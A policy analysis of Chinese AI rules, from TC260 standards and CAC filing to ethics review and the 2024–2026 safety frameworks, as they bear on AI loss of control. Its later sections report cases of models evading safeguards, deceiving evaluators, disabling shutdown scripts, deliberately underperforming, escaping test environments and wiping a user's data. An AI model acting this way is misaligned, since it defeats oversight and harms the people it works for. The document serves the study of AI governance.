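It also lasted only about 20 months. The October 2023 draft does not contain it, so TC260 must have added it during the following four months. Eleven weeks after the final version appeared, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) left it out, and it did not return in the final national standard. It remained in the working document until that standard took effect.

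Neither version of the national standard explains why the clause was dropped. Perhaps the drafters wanted only clauses that an assessor could check. The final standard sets out a test method and an expected result for each requirement, and both would be hard to write for "be cautious". But the May 2024 draft still had a general chapter with nothing in it to test, and the drafters could have kept the clause there. The other likely explanation is that TC260 moved the subject to its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published that September. Both may be true, and either way the subject moved out of a document that companies used for filing and into one they did not need for that purpose.

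### How many of the 31 risks concern control?

The list of 31 risks does not mention loss of control in any sense. On a generous reading, the two risks in the last group relate to malfunction. They cover content that is badly inaccurate, or too unreliable to help the user, when a company uses generative AI for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure, automatic control or medical services. One example would be an AI system that gave a power station wrong instructions. None of the 31 risks relates to evasion or to a general loss of human control.

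The list covers the risks of training data and generated content, and assessors look for these risks in the model's answers. This limits even broad entries such as "endangering national security" and "endangering physical or mental health", which might otherwise be read to cover an AI that attacks a power grid or injures somebody. An agent can delete a database without writing anything that falls under any of the 31 entries.

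Some requirements outside the list come closer to addressing loss of control. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires emergency measures for the model, backups, and protection that matches the risk when a service runs in critical infrastructure. These would help with a malfunction. Providers must also keep the training environment separate from the one serving users, though the stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access, not to contain the model.

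The rule on backdoors comes closest to a test for evasion. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain signal, usually because an attacker planted it during training. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is similar, except that nobody planted the behaviour and the signal is the test itself. A company that looked for backdoors thoroughly might also find this behaviour, but the standard does not require it to look for this and gives no method for finding either.

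### Review and launch

TC260-003 let a company run the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. For each requirement, the company had to report that it conformed, that it did not conform or that the requirement did not apply, and attach evidence. If it did not conform, it could continue the process by explaining what it had done so far and how it planned to comply. If it ran the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the security assessment and for the legal part of that assessment had to sign the report, though one person could sign in two roles. The 2025 standard has no rules on signatures.

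The start-up then applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing with the national CAC. Beijing's office probably has more experience of this than any other. In January 2026, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reported that the city had over 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total. The Interim Measures set no criteria or deadline for either stage of the review. Officials can therefore ask for more than the standard contains, which could in principle include questions about control. Companies also cannot cite a rule to insist on approval, which helps explain the months of waiting that Sheehan described.

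When the filing is complete, the company can launch. It must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Article 10 requires it to state who the service is for and what they can use it for, and to take steps to keep minors from becoming too dependent on it. Article 12 requires it to label generated images and video.

### Duties after launch

Under Article 9, the company counts as the producer of its chatbot's output. If it finds unlawful content, Article 14 requires it to promptly stop generating and transmitting the content and remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the chatbot illegally, the company must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the illegal use.

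Article 14 requires a provider to report only unlawful content or unlawful use. Suppose the chatbot gains the ability to run code, and engineers discover that it has disabled a monitoring tool to finish a task. Article 14 would not require a report, because the chatbot has produced no unlawful content and no user has broken the law. The Cybersecurity Law has a separate duty to report security incidents, which might apply if the chatbot damaged a network or exposed data. If the engineers caught the problem before it did any harm, probably neither duty would apply.

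Article 13 requires a safe, stable and continuous service. To meet this, the standard specifies backups and recovery plans whose stated focus is business continuity. The measures have no provision on whether the provider can switch the system off, which is the problem loss of control raises. They do let the provider suspend a user, and Article 14 would require it to stop a particular kind of output.

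TC260's emergency response guide of September 2025 goes further but is not binding. Zhang and colleagues report that it sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The incidents it covers include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. A company that followed the guide would at least have people and procedures ready if its model did something unexpected.

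Article 15 also requires the company to have a channel for complaints, and Article 19 requires it to cooperate with inspections. Inspectors can ask it to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. An official could use this power to ask how a model behaves when someone tries to stop it, but only for services the measures already cover.

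### How many services have filed, and which breaches lead to penalties

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed 1,245 filings of generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use models already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

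Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October. Chinese companies seem to be launching more products on models that have already been assessed. This is efficient if the main worry is the underlying model's output. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because much of what an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions a developer adds after the assessment.

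The CAC's latest notice also records one change to an existing filing in those two months. Over a thousand services are on file and companies constantly update their models, so most updates evidently do not lead to a change in the filing. Editors at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in their translation of the 2025 standard that it is unclear how far anyone can enforce its stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid pace of new models in China.

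Under Article 21, regulators penalise providers according to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific and technological progress. If none of these laws covers a breach, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

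There is less evidence on how regulators use these powers than on filings. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, and attributes this to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. A 2025 CAC campaign against the misuse of AI targeted services that had skipped filing or registration, apps that "undress" people in photographs, cloned voices and faces, poorly managed training data and missing labels. By June 2025, regulators had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, according to the CAC.

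Officials can detect most of these breaches without access to the company's systems. They can open an app and see that it has no label or filing number, or type in a prompt and read the answer. To check whether a model conceals its abilities, they would need specialist staff and access to the company's systems. Even if they found concealment, they could not punish the company under the measures, which impose no duty concerning it.

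Little public information exists about refusals and delays at the filing stage. The CAC's notices list the services that completed filing, but not how many failed or gave up. Outsiders so far cannot tell how often the assessment blocks a chatbot, or whether a reviewer has ever held one back for a reason other than content.

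## How does China's ethics review treat highly autonomous decision systems?

A developer may need an ethics committee's approval even for a model it keeps in-house, which the CAC's assessment does not cover. The Science and Technology Ethics Review Measures (Trial) set the general rules for ethics review in every field of science. The science ministry, MOST, issued them with nine other bodies in September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December that year. They require a second review, by outside experts, for a short list of risky research that includes some work on highly autonomous AI.

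The CAC was not among the ten bodies, although the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission was.

### Who needs approval, and from whom

Under the measures, which CSET translated in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are each responsible for reviewing their own research. An institution that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, which the measures do not define. Other institutions may set up a committee or commission another institution's committee, in writing, to do the review. A committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the field, people trained in ethics and law, and people from outside the institution.

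Research needs ethics review if it involves human participants, personal data or laboratory animals. It also needs review if it may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and most AI projects would fall under this second criterion. The researcher in charge first assesses the risks and, if the project needs review, applies to the ethics committee with a research plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

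| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | By default | A meeting of at least five members, by two-thirds of those present | 30 days, extendable |
| Simplified review | Minimal risk, small changes to approved work, routine follow-up | At least two members | None set |
| Emergency review | Urgent research, such as in a public emergency | The committee, with a specialist in the field taking part | 72 hours, including any expert re-review |
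| Expert re-review | Research on the annexed list, once the committee has passed it | At least five experts from outside the committee, by two-thirds of the whole panel | 30 days |

"Minimal risk" means the risk of daily life or a health check-up, which shows how much of this system comes from medicine. After approving a project, the committee checks on it at least once a year, or every six months for listed research, and can suspend or end it.

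The measures list breaches that authorities should punish, including forging an approval, starting without one, going beyond its scope, and carrying out listed research without the expert re-review. They set no fines of their own and refer the authorities to existing laws and regulations. The ten bodies probably had no choice, because they issued the measures by joint notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), and MOST's website appears to file them among its normative documents, which cannot create penalties. A company that skips review has therefore broken a clear duty, but any penalty depends on whether a statute punishes the conduct.

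### The item on autonomous systems

The annexed list names seven kinds of research that need expert re-review (专家复核), which CSET translates as "reconsideration". Four are biomedical: creating new species, growing human stem cells in animals, altering the genes of human germ cells or embryos, and clinical studies of brain implants. The other three concern AI:

- "human-computer fusion systems" with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health
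- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or "channel social awareness"
- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy", if they are for "scenarios involving safety or personal health risks"

The item on human-machine fusion concerns a machine's effects on the person joined to it. The item on public opinion closely resembles the CAC's trigger for filing. Only the last item depends on how independently an AI system acts, and almost every word in it is open to interpretation.

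"Automated decision-making" makes more sense here in its ordinary meaning, so that the item covers any system whose choices take effect without a person making them. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 uses the same term more narrowly, for software that analyses people's habits, finances, health or credit and then makes decisions. With that meaning, the item would cover an algorithm that ranks patients for treatment but not a robot that operates on them, which is unlikely to be the intention. Under the ordinary meaning, a language model that drafts a letter for someone to check would fall outside the item, but the same model would come much closer to being covered once its developer gave it tools and let it act.

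No article defines "a high degree of autonomy" (高度自主能力). The phrase could mean that nobody approves each action, that the system runs unattended for long periods, or that it sets its own intermediate goals. A coding agent left to work overnight on a large program would probably qualify under all three readings.

Chinese rules on self-driving cars have the graded scale that the list lacks. Guidelines that MOST released in July 2025 run from Level 0, emergency assistance, to Level 5, full automation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. A 2023 commentary by the law firm Han Kun on a pilot scheme for such cars uses "highly automated driving" (高度自动驾驶) for Level 4 and "conditional" for Level 3. The pilot still required a safety operator in the driver's seat at both levels. By that analogy, a system could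 be highly autonomous even with a person watching it, and a developer could not avoid re-review just by hiring a supervisor. But the analogy is loose, since the car rules say "automated" (自动) while the list says "autonomous" (自主), and no official text applies the driving scale to other AI.

The last phrase, on risky settings, probably excludes the most systems. In Chinese, the system must be 面向 ("aimed at" or "for") a setting with such risks, so the test is what the system was developed for. A general-purpose model isn't aimed at any particular setting, so its developer could truthfully say that the phrase doesn't cover it, even if hospitals and power companies were certain to use the model later.

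The phrase could be read somewhat more widely. In the Chinese wording, which appears in the industry ministry MIIT's explanation of the 2026 AI measures, *《人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）》解读* (2026), the list of risks ends with 等 ("and the like"), which the English translations leave out. 安全 also covers security as well as safety, so a strict reviewer could argue that an agent built to run a company's servers, or to find security holes in its network, is meant for use in a setting with 安全 risks.

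Whether a coding agent needs expert re-review depends largely on what its developer built it to do. An agent that maintains a chemical plant's control software almost certainly needs it. The need is debatable for one that defends computer networks. A general coding assistant may be the most capable of the three, but it probably doesn't need re-review.

Limiting the item to risky settings spares experts from re-reviewing nearly every project on AI agents, including agents that book restaurants. The setting also helps predict how much damage a malfunction would do, because the same error does more harm in an operating theatre than in a spreadsheet. But it is a poor guide to the harm from evasion, because models that deceive their evaluators or break out of a test environment do so in the laboratory, before anyone has chosen a setting for them.

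A large language model is more likely to need re-review by outside experts under the item on public opinion than under the one on highly autonomous decision systems. The experts would then be reviewing it because it might influence what people think, rather than because of what it might do on its own.

### Review before there is a service

Despite these gaps, ethics review covers work that the generative AI measures exclude. It applies to "scientific research, technology development, and other S&T activities", whether or not anyone offers a service to the public. It therefore covers a university laboratory training an agent, or a company that never releases its best model, if the work may pose one of the listed kinds of ethical risk.

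The duties also continue during the research. If a change to the project alters its ethical risks, the person in charge must promptly report this to the committee, which decides whether the work may go on. Engineers who caught their model disabling a monitoring tool would probably not have to report it to the CAC, but they could well have to report it to their own ethics committee. This is especially so under the AI-specific measures of 2026, which require the person in charge to watch for changes in risk, whatever the cause.

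The committee approves a plan, which reveals fewer of the risks in training a model than in a clinical trial. A trial plan describes what will happen to the patients, so a competent reviewer can see most of the dangers. A training plan describes the data, the algorithm and the intended use, but it won't show whether the model will learn to behave differently when tested. The committee can find out only if someone looks for such behaviour later, and the measures set no tests for it. The six-month follow-up interval is also long, since a company may train several models in that time.

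### The AI-specific measures of 2026

The 2023 measures mention controllability once, in a list of principles for algorithms, models and systems. MIIT addressed it in more detail in draft measures on AI ethics, which it published on 7 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the consultation ended on 22 September 2025 and the final text was adopted on 20 March 2026.

The final text is called the Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology (Trial). The Chinese version, which a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute reprinted in its newsletter *清风物语* (2026), is dated 20 March, and the Measures took effect on issue. Some accounts give a later date because the government announced the Measures only at the beginning of April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported them on 3 April as a "trial guideline"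 from ten departments.

Article 15 of the new measures sets out what a committee should concentrate on, and one of its six headings is "controllability and trustworthiness". In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the committee should check three things under this heading:

1. whether the system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference;
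2. whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation;
3. whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

These questions directly concern control and apply to every AI project under review, not just the ones on the list. They are best suited to assessing the risk of malfunction. A committee that took them seriously would ask how an agent behaves when a tool fails and whether someone can stop it halfway through a task. Another heading requires logs that make the whole system traceable, which would help investigators after a malfunction or an attempt at evasion.

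The questions do not fully cover evasion. They concern the user (使用者), who may have a working stop button even if the model resists the developer's corrections. Nothing directs the committee to check whether a model hides abilities from its testers or whether its good behaviour in a test will last. A well-informed committee could still ask about these under "robustness" or "potential risks", but a less informed one could approve the project without asking and still comply fully with Article 15.

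Some of the wording became weaker between the draft and the final text. The draft, which CSET translated in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required developers to ensure that they could take timely remedial measures in an emergency. Under the final text, the committee checks whether they have made a plan. The draft also required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only the expected application. That change matters for loss of control because evasion by an AI system is, by definition, outside its expected application. The drafters did strengthen other parts of the text. They added early-warning measures to the application for review. They also let authorities punish breaches under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law,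 whereas the draft had named only the law on scientific and technological progress.

SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) confirms that the measures have no penalties of their own. The longer list of statutes therefore provides penalties only where a breach of the ethics review rules also breaks one of those statutes. Training a risky agent without seeking the committee's approval, for example, would not obviously break a law on personal information.

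The CAC did sign this time. CSET lists it second, just after MIIT, among the bodies that wrote the draft, while SESEC lists it eighth of ten for the final text. The CAC may have lost influence over the text, or the final list may simply follow official protocol.

### What happened to the 2023 list

The AI measures supplement the 2023 measures. MIIT's explanation describes the 2023 measures as the general rule for all fields, and they still apply to anything the AI measures leave out. The new annex repeats the three AI items from the 2023 list in essentially the same words and omits the biomedical ones. The term "highly autonomous" is still undefined.

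The item on autonomy did not change, even though most AI products were chatbots in September 2023 and by March 2026 companies were selling agents that could run code and operate computers for hours. The drafters had reason to add an item on general-purpose agents, or on models able to copy themselves, but so far they have not. They could do so without a new rule, because both annexes provide for "dynamic" adjustment. MOST alone controlled the first list, while MIIT and MOST now control the AI list together with other departments. If Chinese regulators want outside experts to examine a model for evasion before release, amending this list is probably the quickest way to get that review.

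SESEC finds that the list does less than the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act. The list triggers an extra review but does not impose a set of technical requirements, whereas the EU's high-risk classification does. The panel examines whether the committee's first opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable, rather than reviewing the project afresh, and takes into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development". It can reject the project, but that phrase gives the panel a reason to consider how a refusal would harm the country's industry.

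### Who decides that a project is on the list?

The institution itself decides whether a project needs re-review. The researcher judges whether the project poses an ethical risk at all, and the ethics committee then judges whether it belongs on the list of projects that require re-review. The institution applies for re-review only if both say yes. Centrally owned enterprises and institutions apply to a central ministry, and all others apply to the provincial authorities. Because "a high degree of autonomy" is such a vague term, a committee that wants to avoid delay can decide in good faith that the list does not apply.

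Two measures provide some check on this: anyone may report a suspected violation to the authorities, and institutions must register each listed project within 30 days of its approval and report on such projects every year by 31 March. The user manual for the national platform that handles these filings, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目 用户操作手册* (Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, 2023), shows that the platform had a procedure for listed projects by November 2023. But the register contains only what institutions declare, so it will not reveal projects they should have declared but did not.

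The second weakness is an exemption from expert re-review. Under the 2023 measures, listed research can skip this step if the state already controls it through some form of approval and ethical compliance is a condition of that approval. Article 26 of the AI measures expressly applies this exemption to the CAC's registration and filing systems for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. In its explanation, MIIT presents the article as a way to lighten companies' compliance burden.

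It is debatable whether a CAC filing makes ethics a condition. The generative AI measures require providers to respect ethics, and companies will surely rely on that requirement. But the assessment behind the filing does not test whether a model resists control. If a company built an autonomous agent for hospitals and offered it to the public as a generative AI service, a test of the agent's written output could replace an expert review of its actions. The check would also come before the launch instead of before the research.

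The exemption from re-review probably excuses more systems under the list's item on public opinion than under its item on autonomy. Almost any public chatbot that can sway opinion has to file with the CAC, whereas an autonomous system in a factory often has no filing that would exempt it. A model used only in-house has no such filing either, so it still needs re-review if it is on the list. The exemption never covers the committee's own review.

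Geopolitechs' introduction to its translation says that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article of the measures requires this. If one did, the CAC could refuse a launch because no one had reviewed the system's controllability, a sanction that companies fear.

### Is anyone using it?

No ministry appears to have published a count of expert re-reviews or an example of one for AI, though some may have taken place without publicity.

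In *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System* (2025), Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, criticizes ethics review as it stood before the AI measures. Zhao writes that reviews are often a formality in practice and that the rules are vague about scope, standards and procedure. Zhao uses the term 失控 (loss of control) to describe the review system's failure to control the ethical risks of AI. Zhao proposes requiring review committees only in sensitive fields and using their findings together with security risk assessments to decide what measures to take. The 2026 text addresses part of the criticism by giving committees a fuller set of questions, but it does little about scope.

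Local rules can go further than the national ones. Chongqing's science and technology bureau extended ethics review to activities involving the management, development, supply and use of AI in its *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024). That would cover a company that only operates an agent, which the national item on "research and development" would not cover.

MIIT began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in May 2026, starting in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives the reasons as algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, not loss of control. According to GMT8 Press, a financial news site, the programme's tasks include organising expert re-review of high-risk AI projects. At a State Council Information Office press conference on 26 August 2026, MIIT said it was still organising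 ethics review trials in several cities, almost three years after the duty to submit highly autonomous systems to outside experts took effect. It also promised to work on aligning AI with human values, so that AI would be "used by people and controlled by people".

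## What do the 2024, 2025 and 2026 safety frameworks say about AI escaping human control?

When MIIT promised AI "controlled by people" in August 2026, it repeated a demand Chinese officials had made for about five years. In September 2021, an expert committee under MOST published ethical norms for AI, which gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time and called for AI to stay under human control. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's position on international AI rules, which also called on developers to ensure that AI stays under human control. In a December 2024 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) summarized the Initiative's safety message as a call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

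Neither text explained how AI might escape human control. TC260 has tried to explain it in each of its three frameworks, and its explanation has changed every year. Its proposed responses have developed more slowly.

### Framework 1.0: the last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, the last of which is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In this scenario, AI acquires outside resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The official English version calls this "a risk". The Chinese version is more cautious, and The Straits Times translates it as saying only that nobody can rule the scenario out.

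TC260's short-lived clause of February 2024 named deception, self-replication and self-modification as hazards. Only self-replication appears in the framework's scenario. This may be because the framework had different drafters, but the change made the hazard more dramatic and harder to act on. An evaluator can test whether a model deceives people or alters its own code, but it is much less clear how anyone would test for self-awareness or decide when a program has started to "seek power".

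TC260 listed the scenario among the ethical risks of applying AI, after discrimination and changes to the "traditional social order", such as new views on employment, fertility and education. The scenario is not among the 13 risks that TC260 considered inherent in the technology. This classification affects the response because the framework's countermeasures follow its categories. For risks inherent in models, TC260 recommended changes to how developers build them, such as secure development standards. Most of its measures for application risks concern systems already in use.

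A table at the end of the framework matches each risk to its technical countermeasures. For the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable and competes with humanity for control, TC260 listed only one countermeasure, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. It listed the same measure for the risk that AI changes the social order, including attitudes to having children.

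This is good advice for the power station, but it does little about an AI that can copy itself to outside servers. Such an AI might well do so first in a developer's laboratory, which is not a key sector. Once copies are running elsewhere, an emergency switch in one building stops only the copy there.

A single entry is weak evidence, because the table contains at least one other strange match. TC260 used the phrase "loss of control" for a different risk, in which AI in finance, energy or transport fails because of improper use or an outside attack. The only technical measure it listed for this risk was to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. The measure just above it in the table, which confines a system to a preset scope of service, would have fitted much better, so the drafters may have mixed the two up.

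In a different chapter, TC260 made a more promising recommendation for dealing with the gravest scenario. It proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, along with systems in particular sectors, and requiring them to have safety protection from design and development onwards. The CAC's rules lack this kind of capability-based trigger, which could cover a model that a company never offers to the public. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

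Among the framework's guidelines for particular groups, the clearest statement on human control is, oddly, for users in key sectors rather than developers. These users should make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control" and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A hospital can keep paper records and trained staff, but it cannot examine how a supplier trained the model, and it is unlikely to find out in time if the model misbehaves only when nobody is checking. The ten guidelines for developers include finding reliable ways to align a model with human values, testing it in simulated environments and being able to return to an earlier version. None mentions checking whether a model can replicate itself or acquire resources.

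Service providers should promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. This recommendation is broader than the reporting duty in the generative AI measures and could well cover a chatbot that disabled a monitoring tool, but it is not binding.

### Framework 2.0: a sudden leap in intelligence

TC260 added a new first step to the scenario in the second version, released on 15 September 2025. AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times.

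A sudden leap is worse for regulators than steady progress. If AI improves steadily, the first systems that resist control will probably do it badly, and officials can learn from the failures by collecting incident reports and revising standards, which is roughly how China has regulated AI so far. After a large leap, the first serious incident could come from a system that people can no longer stop. To prepare for the new scenario, regulators would therefore have to take precautions before there is much evidence that they are needed.

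TC260 also added a fifth principle for the whole document, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In the first version, a year earlier, human control was the last entry in a list of risks. The Straits Times reports that an expert interpretation on the CAC's website described the new principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

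The other main addition was a scheme for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the first version had only the general idea of grading AI systems. The second version grades their risks by three criteria (application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application) and sets five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The higher the level, the stronger the safety measures should be.

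"Level of intelligence" is the important criterion for loss of control because it concerns the AI itself rather than its audience. How much it helps depends on how the grade combines the three criteria. A company's most capable model, running unattended on the company's research servers before release, would rank high on intelligence and low on scale, and its scenario, internal research, might look harmless. The model would be graded near the top if the highest criterion decided the grade, but an average could put it in the middle, below a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users.

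SESEC notes that TC260 was inviting experts to work on a national standard for grading, which would be a natural place to settle such details. The standard's title refers to the classification and grading of AI *applications*, so it could leave out a model that has no application yet. Evasion may first appear in such a model.

Grading also fits badly with the new scenario, because a company grades a system on what it knows at the time. If the system's intelligence then leaps, the grade and the safety measures the company chose to match it will be wrong just when they matter.

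TC260 also rearranged its guidelines. The first version addressed developers, providers and two kinds of user separately, while the second makes recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. This is probably better for addressing loss-of-control risk, since it directs attention to development as well as use.

It is hard to tell how high a priority loss of control was for China's leaders. Sheehan and Singer read the second framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, which is not the same as a decision by the leadership. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), which it considered unlikely in the near term and therefore ranked a medium-to-low priority for governance.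 An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks that Beijing has opened AI safety, including questions of control, for discussion but has not made up its mind.

The CAC also has its own reasons for updating the text. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the agency maintains its influence over AI safety through TC260's yearly revisions. The CAC would therefore want each version to cover the latest worry, even if its superiors were undecided about it. So the frameworks' growing coverage of loss of control is good evidence that Chinese experts take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that the leadership does. Xi's own call for human control in July 2026 is better evidence of the leadership's view.

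### Framework 3.0: from a future risk to reported incidents

Two research bodies with close ties to internet regulation, the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, helped to draft the third version, according to Xinhua. In the preface, TC260 describes AI moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". It goes well beyond the 2024 text by claiming that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

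The framework's preface says the matter needs attention and vigilance. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, cites the warning to argue that China and the United States should slow their race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. Slowing down would not fit easily with the rest of the framework, whose principles still make innovation in AI the "first priority", as they did in 2024.

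The clause on evasion, headed "behaviour departing from expectations", is more specific. According to the clause, a model might get around safeguards or deceive its evaluators in order to complete a task. This explanation doesn't depend on the model being self-aware or wanting power. The clause appears among the safety risks of models, next to made-up answers and malicious instructions hidden in a user's input. Developers already test for both of those, so they can treat evasion as one more defect to look for.

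Two boxes in the framework report incidents. According to the first, which covers shutdown scripts, deliberate poor performance and escapes from test environments, such behaviour calls into question whether people can control or interrupt a system's operation and whether safety evaluations work at all. In the second, on cyberattacks, TC260 wrote that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. It blamed a combination of causes, saying that once an agent has network access and can run programs, a flaw in its reasoning can turn directly into a real operation if isolation and live monitoring are too weak.

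TC260 relied mostly on other people's reports for this, but Chinese researchers have similar findings. 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary by Hu Naying of CAICT, says that the institute reproduced such behaviour, and that under certain test conditions some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (Li Xinling, 2026) reports a smaller accident, which the Tsinghua professor Xu Ke described at a computing conference in October 2026. A student had asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside an isolated environment, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data.

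Hu warns that these cases do not prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious, and that some of the tests ran with the safeguards of public products switched off. An agent that looks up published test material does far less harm than one that breaks into a working system, though both have overstepped. Hu's caution seems fair, because the incidents are good evidence that evasion happens but cannot show that the general loss of control in the 2024 scenario is close.

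The framework's section on robots uses the word 失控 (loss of control) for ordinary malfunction. It describes one machine in an automated warehouse or on a production line going out of control, and the failure spreading to the others until the whole system stops or causes a chain of accidents. The scale of such a malfunction can depend on what is connected to the machine.

TC260 also noted a weakness of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. If a developer discovered that its open model tended to evade control, it could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch off the old one. This matters especially in China, where several leading developers release their models openly.

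The 2026 framework keeps the 2025 title of the principle on preventing loss of control, but the principle now begins with agents. TC260 calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks" such as agents' behaviour getting out of control. It then calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control, a phrase used in the 2021 norms. Another principle lists the dangers that call for timely measures, which now include threats to human survival and development. The corresponding 2024 list included threats to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights, but not to human survival.

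Agents also have their own appendix, a risk-management framework that runs about nine pages in the Chinese text, longer than the whole chapter on technical countermeasures. The body of the framework sorts agents' risks into four groups: badly managed identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and memory that attackers can corrupt or steal. Companies can reduce most of these risks with fairly ordinary security work, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and checking the tools it calls.

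### How the hazard and the response changed

| Version | Hazard | Cause | Response | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI replicates itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control | Fast progress in AI | Emergency controls in key sectors; registration above an unspecified threshold | Mainly organisations that use AI in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | Much the same, but after a leap in intelligence | A sudden, unexpectedly large advance | A principle on preventing loss of control; measures matched to five risk levels | Whoever is responsible at each stage of the life cycle |
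| 3.0 (2026), evasion | A model exceeds its authority, deceives evaluators or refuses instructions | Pursuit of a task, with weak isolation and monitoring | Technical measures for models; risk management for agents | Developers, service providers and users |
| 3.0 (2026), general loss of control | AI develops beyond human foresight and control | AI that improves itself | Vigilance; laws, monitoring and emergency systems still to build | Nobody in particular |

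TC260's description of the hazard became more concrete over the three years, mainly because TC260 split the hazard up. The 2024 framework treated AI evading its developer's limits and humans losing control of AI in general as parts of one scenario. The 2026 framework covers evasion in its own clause, with incidents and causes, but still mostly just warns about the general loss of control.

### Do the measures match the danger?

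The remedies match the risk of malfunction reasonably well, since both the causes and the fixes are familiar. For example, a competent company can fix an agent with too many permissions within a week. China Central Television reported that the third framework calls for companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, and to be able to detect, locate and deal with problems.

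Evasion is harder because it can defeat the tools meant to detect it. The third framework keeps the level of intelligence as a criterion for grading risk, so someone has to measure how capable a model is. But the clause on unexpected behaviour warns that models may hide their abilities from evaluators. A model that does this well would receive too low a grade and weaker safeguards, and the better it is at deceiving its testers, the bigger the error could be. Grading works for hazards that don't change their behaviour when tested, which is broadly true of a buggy warehouse robot.

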